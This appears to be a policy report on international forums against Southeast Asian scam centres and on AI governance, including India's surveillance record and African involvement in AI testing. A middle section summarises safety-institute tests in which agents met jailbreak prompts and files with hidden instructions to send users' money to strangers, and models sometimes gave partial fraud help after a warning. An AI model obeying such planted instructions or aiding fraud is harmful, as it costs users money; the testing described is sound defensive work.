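The East Asia Summit brings together the ASEAN countries and eight others: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In Manila on 17 November 2026, its leaders adopted a statement on online scams and related offences. The fullest news account, 日本時事新聞's *東アジア首脳会議、首相がホルムズ海峡の自由な航行を要求 詐欺拠点対策で首脳声明* (2026), reports that the leaders urged their investigators, financial regulators and telecoms authorities to discuss ways of sharing information, and to investigate jointly where appropriate. They agreed to cooperate on recovering stolen money and dismantling scam centres, including through joint border operations organised by INTERPOL and ASEAN's association of police chiefs. They also wanted stronger identity checks and better systems for detecting fraud.

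The leaders also called for digital and financial literacy programmes to teach consumers about scams, Nuval (2026) reports in *Adoption of anti-scam principles key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*.

Many early reports quoted a draft that the Associated Press had seen four days before the summit. The adopted text appears to be very close to it. The draft described in ABC News' *Southeast Asian leaders, with US and Chinese counterparts, will renew alarm* (2026) expresses the same "grave concern" and lists the same six underlying causes, including poverty, outdated laws and corruption. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar all belong to this forum, so the mention of corruption weakens the theory that AI summits avoid fraud to spare those governments embarrassment.

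The leaders were less direct about AI than their foreign ministers had been. In July, ASEAN's *Chair's Statement of the 16th East Asia Summit (EAS) Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) recorded the ministers' view that scam networks were increasingly using "new and emerging technologies", including AI and cryptocurrency. The leaders' draft referred instead to "digital and other advanced technologies". Neither group asked AI developers to do anything specific, but the ministers' statement links AI with organised fraud in a sentence, which no AI summit declaration has done.

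On the same day in Manila, ASEAN and the United States adopted a work plan and ten principles for cooperation between governments and companies against scams. The principles include cross-border coordination, transparency and accountability. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines called their adoption an "immediate result" of the meeting, according to Nuval. But ASEAN's digital ministers had already endorsed the American-led principles in January, as the US-ASEAN Business Council reported. The leaders' approval was new, and the work plan may be too, if it assigns specific tasks to specific companies.

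The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, said that China, Australia, South Korea and the UN had all raised scams in their separate talks with ASEAN that week (Nuval, 2026, *ASEAN, dialogue partners tackle solutions to rampant online scams*). ASEAN also adopted a declaration on the fair recruitment of migrant workers, which covers fake job offers and the rescue of people caught by them. Governments hope to start implementing it in early 2027. If it works, the gangs could find it harder to recruit captives.

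Two days after the summit, South Korea, the United States and eleven other countries committed to considering "targeted" economic sanctions and entry bans, according to IANS's *S. Korea, 11 other countries issue statement on cooperation against online scams* (2026). These would apply to criminals and to people who knowingly help them, who could include corrupt officials or bankers. Six ASEAN countries joined (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam), but Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and China did not. As with the AI declarations, the smaller group agreed to firmer wording than the summit had, but without the governments that control the places where most of the centres operate.

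### Cambodia as host

Cambodia held the International Conference on Combating Online Scams in Phnom Penh on 23 and 24 September 2026. Governments, police forces, banks, telephone companies and technology firms from more than 20 countries attended, according to Xinhua's *Anti-cyber fraud conference in Cambodia concludes with adoption of Phnom Penh Declaration* (2026). The conference brought together far more of the kinds of organisations that deal with scams than any AI summit has. It adopted eleven commitments, including ones to coordinate enforcement, tackle illegal money flows, protect victims and dismantle scam compounds. The Cambodian organisers expected more countries to endorse them afterwards. The declaration is voluntary, but its official title, given by Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Phnom Penh Declaration on Acting Together towards Breaking the Chain* (2026), includes the ambitious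 goal of "Eradication of Online Scams".

Prime Minister Hun Manet told the conference that Cambodia would "never be a safe haven" for scams. His government reported that it had dismantled 663 scam sites between July 2025 and August 2026, including 86 large compounds, and deported more than 22,000 foreigners, according to *Global cooperation against online scams urged at Cambodia conference* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The number of large compounds also shows how big the trade had become in a country of 17 million people. The deportation figure does not show how many of those people were trafficking victims or whether anyone prosecuted the owners.

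There are good reasons to doubt the host, Cambodia. In 2025, Amnesty International accused its government of deliberately ignoring abuses in more than 50 compounds. That October, the United States and Britain sanctioned Prince Group, a conglomerate whose founder, Chen Zhi, had advised two Cambodian prime ministers. The company denied wrongdoing. CNA's *Cambodia no 'safe haven' for scams, prime minister tells anti-fraud summit* (2026) reported that Cambodia wanted to showcase its crackdown.

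A government with a bad record that wants better publicity can still close real scam compounds. Other countries also need Cambodia's cooperation, because their police cannot raid a building in Sihanoukville. The conference would be more convincing if Cambodia let outsiders inspect the closed sites and published how many owners and officials it has convicted.

### The fraud summits and the UN treaty

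Britain held the first in a series of fraud summits in London in March 2024. Ministers from the G7 countries, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, which all have many victims, agreed a non-binding communiqué. None of the three countries with the most scam centres took part. The UN and INTERPOL then organised a larger summit in Vienna in March 2026. That month, INTERPOL also warned about AI-run fraud campaigns, and technology companies agreed an accord against scams. The accord is voluntary, like the pledges companies make at AI summits.

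The UN Convention against Cybercrime, by contrast, is a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force, and will then bind only the countries that have ratified it. At their July 2026 meeting, the East Asia Summit's foreign ministers supported carrying out the convention, according to ASEAN.

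Countries that join the treaty must criminalize several kinds of conduct, including fraud committed by deceiving someone through a computer system. That fits romance baiting well, whether a person or an AI system writes the messages. They must also give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests from abroad. The treaty has no special rules for AI, but a company that stores users' chatbot conversations might count as a "service provider", in which case investigators could seek a scammer's chat records through the company's home country. This would help solve crimes, but it would not oblige the company to test its models for misuse.

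Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a coalition of technology companies objected to the treaty. Their main concern is that it lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some countries punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the government that severely. The critics also fear that prosecutors will use the treaty against security researchers, who break into systems to find weaknesses.

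Supporters point out that the treaty forbids countries from interpreting it as permitting the suppression of human rights, and that a government may refuse a request if it suspects discrimination. Protection therefore depends largely on whether governments do refuse. The objection is especially relevant to scam centres, because officials who protect the compounds could use wider surveillance powers to find the workers, charities and journalists who expose the trade.

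### The UN's new AI bodies

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review the evidence and report to the Dialogue each year. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI.

Neither was set up to deal with fraud. The General Assembly's list of subjects for the Dialogue includes trustworthy AI, human rights, unequal access, human oversight and open-source models, but not crime. Fraud could still be discussed under "social and economic implications", which is also on the list. Albert Rösti's speech at the Dialogue did not mention organised crime, which suggests that fraud was not a priority for the countries he spoke for.

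The panel could be more useful than the Dialogue on this subject. It could recommend a standard way for police to record the use of AI in fraud, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime could then ask governments to use it in their crime figures. This wouldn't require a new treaty, but it would need money and the cooperation of police forces that are often short of technical staff.

### What falls between the forums

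| Forum | Members | Legal force | AI developers present | Attention to AI | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | About 90 countries in 2026 | None | Yes | The main subject, but fraud is absent | Left to the next host |
| ASEAN ministers | 11 countries | None | Not as members | Dealt with separately from scams | Working groups and senior officials |
| East Asia Summit | 19 countries | None | No | Foreign ministers named scam networks' use of AI | Through ASEAN bodies |
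| Phnom Penh conference | Over 20 countries | None | Technology firms attended | Not prominent in the reported commitments | More endorsements sought |
| Fraud summits | 11 countries in London, more in Vienna | None | Some signed a separate accord | Growing | Further summits |
| UN cybercrime treaty | Countries that ratify | Binding once in force | No | No special rules | Regular conference of member countries |
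| UN Global Dialogue and panel | All UN members; 40 experts | None | May attend | The main subject | Yearly scientific report |

If a captive in Myanmar used a chatbot to court a pensioner in Brazil as part of a scam, several organisations would each have part of the evidence. The chatbot's developer could see an account writing affectionate messages to dozens of people. The pensioner's bank could see unusual transfers, a telephone company might see where the captive's connection comes from, and the police might know about the compound. ASEAN's crime ministers want banks, telephone companies and police to share what they know, but they have not asked AI developers to join. The developers go to AI summits, where they are unlikely to meet the other three groups.

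The crime forums have some reason to leave AI developers out. Gangs ran the same scams before they had chatbots, and freezing a bank account stops a theft more reliably than closing a chatbot account, which a gang can replace within minutes. AI companies are also mostly in the United States and China, beyond the reach of Southeast Asian regulators. But both countries belong to the East Asia Summit, and the United States has a work plan with ASEAN on cooperation with companies. The United States and ASEAN could add AI developers to that plan and ask them to report accounts linked to scam centres, without waiting for an AI summit to address the subject.

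Victims are missing from nearly all of these meetings, although governments do discuss them. At their May 2026 summit, ASEAN's leaders welcomed efforts to protect and assist scam survivors, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN enhances fight against cybercrime, online scams* (2026). But police officers and AI developers need the kind of detail that survivors who have worked inside the centres know, such as which tools the managers buy and which safeguards they have learned to avoid.

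### Has cooperation reduced scams?

Cooperation has closed compounds, but there is little evidence that it has reduced the total harm. UNODC's estimates of losses more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while ASEAN governments were adopting a series of declarations. Losses might have grown faster without those declarations. At the Phnom Penh conference, more than a year into Cambodia's crackdown, UNODC's Delphine Schantz said that losses were "growing rapidly", and INTERPOL's Nicholas Court said the threat from fraud was still growing, as Xinhua reported.

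UNODC found that gangs under police pressure set up again in other countries, so much of the activity seems to have moved. A raid closes a building and removes some workers, but the managers often keep their money, customer lists and training manuals. This is a good argument for the thirteen countries' plan to concentrate on gang leaders and their assets, and also for including poorer countries outside Asia in these forums before the gangs arrive.

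Many scams would continue even if every compound closed. Shopping, investment and employment fraud are the most common kinds in Asia, according to the survey cited by Nuval, and people can run a fake online shop from almost anywhere. Victims also get little help. *Nearly Half of Reported Scam Incidents Go Unresolved Across Southeast Asia* (2026), from the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, suggests that reporting a scam often achieves nothing, which discourages others from coming forward.

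Better results have come from cooperation inside a single country. Australia opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023 to help banks, telephone companies, online platforms and the government share information. Reported losses fell by about a quarter the next year, to roughly A$2 billion. One year's fall could have several causes, and Australia has richer banks and stronger regulators than most of its neighbours. This kind of protection works wherever the scammers are, so a gang cannot escape it by moving its compound across a border, though it can target victims in countries where banks make fewer checks.

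## Do broad declarations fit local conditions?

A broad declaration can help people in a particular place if someone turns it into specific work there. The clearest example from the summits is joint testing by the AI safety institutes, which measured how readily AI agents help with fraud in languages such as Kiswahili and Hindi. The record on trust is weaker. India asked other governments to endorse "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" while its police used facial recognition without a law specifically governing its use. Inclusion has also been limited, since African researchers contribute to AI testing but seldom control it.

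### Do safeguards work in other languages?

The institute network that leaders agreed at Seoul to create has published three joint exercises. Singapore led the one most concerned with language, which took place in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Human markers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

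On average, they accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these prompts were acceptable. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave part of the harmful instructions after a warning, which a scammer can ignore.

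National law also affected the results. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for wrongdoing in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Even a perfectly translated test question can be wrong for a particular country.

In July 2025 the institutes tested AI agents equipped with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Eight of the languages were the same as before. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. About half the tasks concerned fraud. Some were explicit requests to do something criminal. In others, an innocent task led the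 agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved.

An agent passed if it refused a criminal request, ignored a hidden instruction or handled an innocent request safely. The larger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. Figures from the Japanese and Kenyan institutes allow a rough comparison of how often the agents refused openly fraudulent requests.

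| Language of the request | Better agent | Worse agent | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% refused | 44% refused | Japanese institute |
| Japanese | 53% refused | 33% refused | Japanese institute |
| Kiswahili | 39% refused | 19% refused | Kenyan institute |

Different people marked the English and Kiswahili answers, so stricter marking may explain part of the gap. The pattern also doesn't hold for every danger. One agent resisted all 13 hidden instructions in the Kiswahili fraud tasks, while neither agent resisted more than four in English. Seah and colleagues found no consistent difference between languages across the whole exercise, and each result comes from a single run. Even so, the better agent did not refuse six in ten openly fraudulent requests in Kiswahili, which is a problem for Kenya whatever the agent's score in English.

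Automated marking was unreliable too. The institutes had two other AI models judge the agents, and the judges disagreed with human markers on about a third of the Kiswahili fraud tasks. In most languages they were more lenient than the human markers, so a regulator that relied on them would probably overestimate the agents' safety.

The cybersecurity part had less to do with any particular place. British, EU and Australian evaluators ran two models on sets of hacking puzzles while changing settings such as how much text the models could process. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate far more than any setting did. This finding helps institutes design better tests, but it doesn't show whether a hospital in Nairobi is more exposed to attack than one in London.

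For Southeast Asia, the main gap is the choice of languages. Neither exercise included Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Thai or Vietnamese, and the agent test dropped Malay. Researchers outside the network have begun to fill the gap. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is a set of safety tests for the region's languages and cultures, and *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) covers Singlish, Malay and Tamil, though it addresses toxic content rather than fraud. All the models in the joint exercises are now well behind the best ones, so the methods and translated tasks are more valuable than the scores.

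### Trust and the host state

Indian critics have asked whether the New Delhi summit's host could be trusted with AI. During the summit, cameras around the site compared people's faces with police databases of "suspected individuals" and repeat protesters, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026). More than 20,000 personnel relied on the system, which had 32 control rooms, and some officers wore smart glasses.

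In July 2026 the Delhi police used facial recognition at student protests over leaked exam papers. They told the Supreme Court that the software picked out only people with criminal records (Jain, 2026, *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*). Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* gives their figure for one week as 2,873 people. But a camera has to scan everybody's face to find the ones that match, and the figure doesn't show how many people the police scanned or how many matches were wrong.

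A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of India's upper house, has asked the court to stop such surveillance at peaceful protests until Parliament passes a law to authorise and regulate it. He says in his petition that the police did no privacy assessment, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). The court agreed in August to hear the case. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition (Kava and Karunakaran, *Explained*). The police have continued to expand their equipment. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reports plans for riot vans equipped with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras.

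Critics also accuse the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party of using AI to spread hatred. The Wire's *Report Flags Use of AI for Hate, Surveillance* describes several cases in which the party used AI-generated videos and images to promote sectarian stories and attack opposition leaders. The cases come from a report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, which both campaign on these subjects.

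The government has responded to deepfakes in general with rules, due to take effect on 20 February 2026, that require labels on synthetic content and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after a court or government order. Tech Policy Press' *India's Global AI Pitch Masks a Troubling Reality at Home* argues that the deadline could increase censorship and that the rules are unlikely to deal with hate speech effectively. Because the rules depend partly on government orders, they offer poor protection against material from the governing party.

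The best-documented harm is in welfare. Since 2016 the state of Telangana has used a system called Samagra Vedika, which merges databases to decide who qualifies for benefits and to find fraudulent or duplicate claims (Amnesty International, *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights*, 2024). When it wrongly matches two people's records, a poor family can appear to own somebody else's car and lose its benefits. Amnesty International (2024) took up the subject after Al Jazeera reported such cases, and later put the number of people excluded in the thousands. A state government runs this system, so the national government is not directly to blame. But the case shows that using AI against fraud can seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong.

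India's official position is that existing law can deal with most of these problems. Its November 2025 AI guidelines state that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" for now, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The guidelines rely on criminal law, anti-discrimination law, voluntary standards and amendments where gaps appear. This approach is defensible for a country that wants its AI industry to grow, but it requires victims to discover and prove the harm, which is very difficult for someone whose benefits stop because of an error in a merged database. The guidelines also do not recommend independent oversight of AI in policing or welfare.

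Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) concluded that the summits were "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at securing binding protections and safeguards. The evidence from India supports at least the "largely irrelevant" part. Rahim cannot use the New Delhi Declaration in court, and it names no limit on surveillance that he could quote. His petition relies on an Indian privacy judgment that requires surveillance to be lawful and proportionate and to have a legitimate purpose.

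### Inclusion and the work of testing AI

AI also depends on people in poorer countries who label data, translate and check answers. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, described this labour as underpaid and hoped that India would use the summit to seek fairer terms for it. African researchers who test AI systems are a more specific, well-documented case.

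Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings. They asked who designed each test and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. African researchers had a high degree of independence in only two projects: SAfriSenti, a South African language project, and a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda. But SAfriSenti relied on volunteers to label its data, and Sunbird depended on a grant.

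African institutions had much less control over a study led from Barcelona, for which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of fetuses. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were credited as co-authors for collecting the images, but none had a role in design or analysis. The study needed only a single consumer graphics card, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle to a larger role.

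Kenya's AI safety institute had a larger part in the agent test. Its staff wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili, marked the answers and became co-authors. But Singapore ran the fraud tests on its own platform and provided the scoring tools, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any joint exercise. Kenya could therefore contribute its knowledge of local fraud, but there is no evidence that it could repeat the test when a new model came out. Canada ran no models either, so national wealth is not the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

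In the New Delhi text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the endorsers took note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a "playbook" on developing an AI workforce. A volunteer who labels text in Johannesburg might eventually get free training as a result, but the endorsers promised nothing about pay, contracts, credit or control of the data that workers produce.

The voluntary charter on access to AI resources could be more useful to researchers, but access can be temporary. Several of the African projects relied on technology companies for free credits, which expire and may not be renewed. Adan and colleagues want participants in joint tests to have direct access to models and to lead at least one part of the work. The institute network could make these changes without another declaration.

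### What regional groups thought of New Delhi

Three organisations that work with people in Africa, Latin America and Asia all valued the summit's wider participation but wanted more definite results.

Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* credits India with more representative endorsers and a broader agenda than earlier hosts, but calls the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The think tank also regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers. It wants safety work to cover immediate harms in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate and discrimination. It gives the summit too much credit when it says the endorsers committed to adopting frameworks for "interoperable, sovereign AI", because the declaration contains no such promise.

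Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, was harsher about the content. In *AI Impact Summit* (2026), it complained that the outcome left out human rights and favoured the business of large technology companies. It also objected that the exhibition displayed AI for military use and surveillance beside educational products. But it welcomed the declaration's references to other international work and to national sovereignty, which it thought important in a text that both China and the United States endorsed. It found the week useful for meeting allies from other parts of the Global South.

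The most favourable account comes from people who worked with the organisers. Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* describes a year of contact with the Indian government that led to official recognition for some of the initiative's events and helped shape the companies' promise on multilingual testing. The initiative ran these events with a research centre in Delhi, so it has an interest in presenting the work as a success, and its sponsors included Google and Amazon. Participants still found a gap between safety commitments and their practical use. Only about 5% of attendees at its main event came from Southeast and East Asia, so there was little input from the region with the scam centres, even though the event was meant to widen participation.

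### Turning one passage into a duty

Kenya is a good place to try out the declaration's passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" because it endorsed the text, has a safety institute, and has a starting figure for fraud in Kiswahili from the 2025 agent test. A Kenyan law could apply the passage by requiring any company that offers a general-purpose AI system in Kenya to let the national institute test whether the system helps with fraud, and to publish what it does about the results. No government has proposed this duty. The table shows which parts exist and which are invented here as an illustration.

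| Question | The duty in Kenya | Exists already | Illustration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The institute tests, and a regulator enforces | An institute with a permanent team | The law, the regulator's powers and guaranteed access to models |
| What does it test? | 400 openly fraudulent requests, plus innocent tasks and long conversations | 77 fraud tasks in Kiswahili, ten of them written in Kenya | The larger set |
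| In which languages? | English, Kiswahili and messages that mix them | Tests in English and Kiswahili | The mixed messages |
| What do they report? | Refusals by language, accounts closed for fraud, and closures reversed on appeal | Public reports on the joint tests | Regular company figures for Kenya |
| What number shows success? | At least 90% refused in Kiswahili, and no more than five points below English | The 2025 results of 39% and 19% | Both targets |
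| Who pays? | Companies, through a fee based on their number of Kenyan users | Grants and company credits for some African testing | The fee |

The number of requests matters because small tests give unstable results. The 2025 exercise had 64 openly fraudulent tasks in Kiswahili. On a test of that size, a model that refuses 90% of such requests overall could easily score anywhere from 83% to 97%. With 400 tasks, the likely range narrows to 87% to 93%. The innocent tasks help detect a model that reaches the target by refusing almost everything, which would make it useless to honest Kenyans.

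Because the AI judges often marked answers wrongly, people fluent in Kiswahili would have to mark at least a large sample themselves. Their wages might exceed the computing bill, since Sunbird AI's study needed only about 20 hours on a high-end chip. A fee collected by the government would also protect the institute from a company that threatened to withdraw free credits after a bad result, although the institute would then need protection from political pressure.

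Refusals only partly measure success because much of what scammers ask for looks innocent, so the duty also includes figures on closed accounts. It includes the appeals figure because Telangana showed that a system should not count as a success if it wrongly treats honest people as fraudsters. Kenya would also have to track reported losses, since a model could reach both targets while gangs switched to another model.

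Under the same duty, Cambodia would have to test in the victims' languages as well as Khmer. Workers in the compounds write largely to victims abroad, so tests in Khmer alone would help protect Cambodians but miss much of the fraud committed from Cambodia. The country would probably need help from Singapore's institute to test in the other languages.

### Does vague wording leave useful room?

Defenders of broad declarations can reply that governments should agree on a general aim and then each write rules that suit their own country's laws and problems. Derechos Digitales accepts part of this argument, as it thinks the New Delhi text rightly leaves room for national debate. Mishra notes that Brazil wants regulation based on rights and clear duties for large technology companies, while India is closer to the American approach. Both endorsed the declaration, but one of them might well have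 rejected a more detailed text. The copyright question in the Cantonese test is a small example of the same problem, since a single global rule would have been wrong in Canada.

But the flexibility of a broad declaration is useful only if countries act on it. Derechos Digitales adds that this flexibility will matter where institutions can resist pressure from companies and from governments' own security interests. India has used it to go without a dedicated law on facial recognition. Kenya could adopt the fraud duty now, but it could have done so without endorsing the declaration, which gives it no deadline or money.

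More precise wording might not have been enough either. Gupta points out that the G20 countries, with India as host, adopted a framework for digital public services that explicitly included human rights and transparency. Around the same time, India passed a data protection law that, according to transparency activists, "fundamentally weakened" the public's right to information.

The institutes' fraud tests suggest that a vague text can be useful when institutions with staff and a continuing job can act on it. The leaders at Seoul didn't mention fraud, but they agreed to link such institutes, which later chose fraud as a subject because criminals were already using AI for it. The New Delhi endorsers recognised a shared library of safety tools but didn't make any institution responsible for using it. They could have left countries just as free to set their own laws and still asked each one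 to choose a local harm, measure it and publish the result before the Geneva summit.
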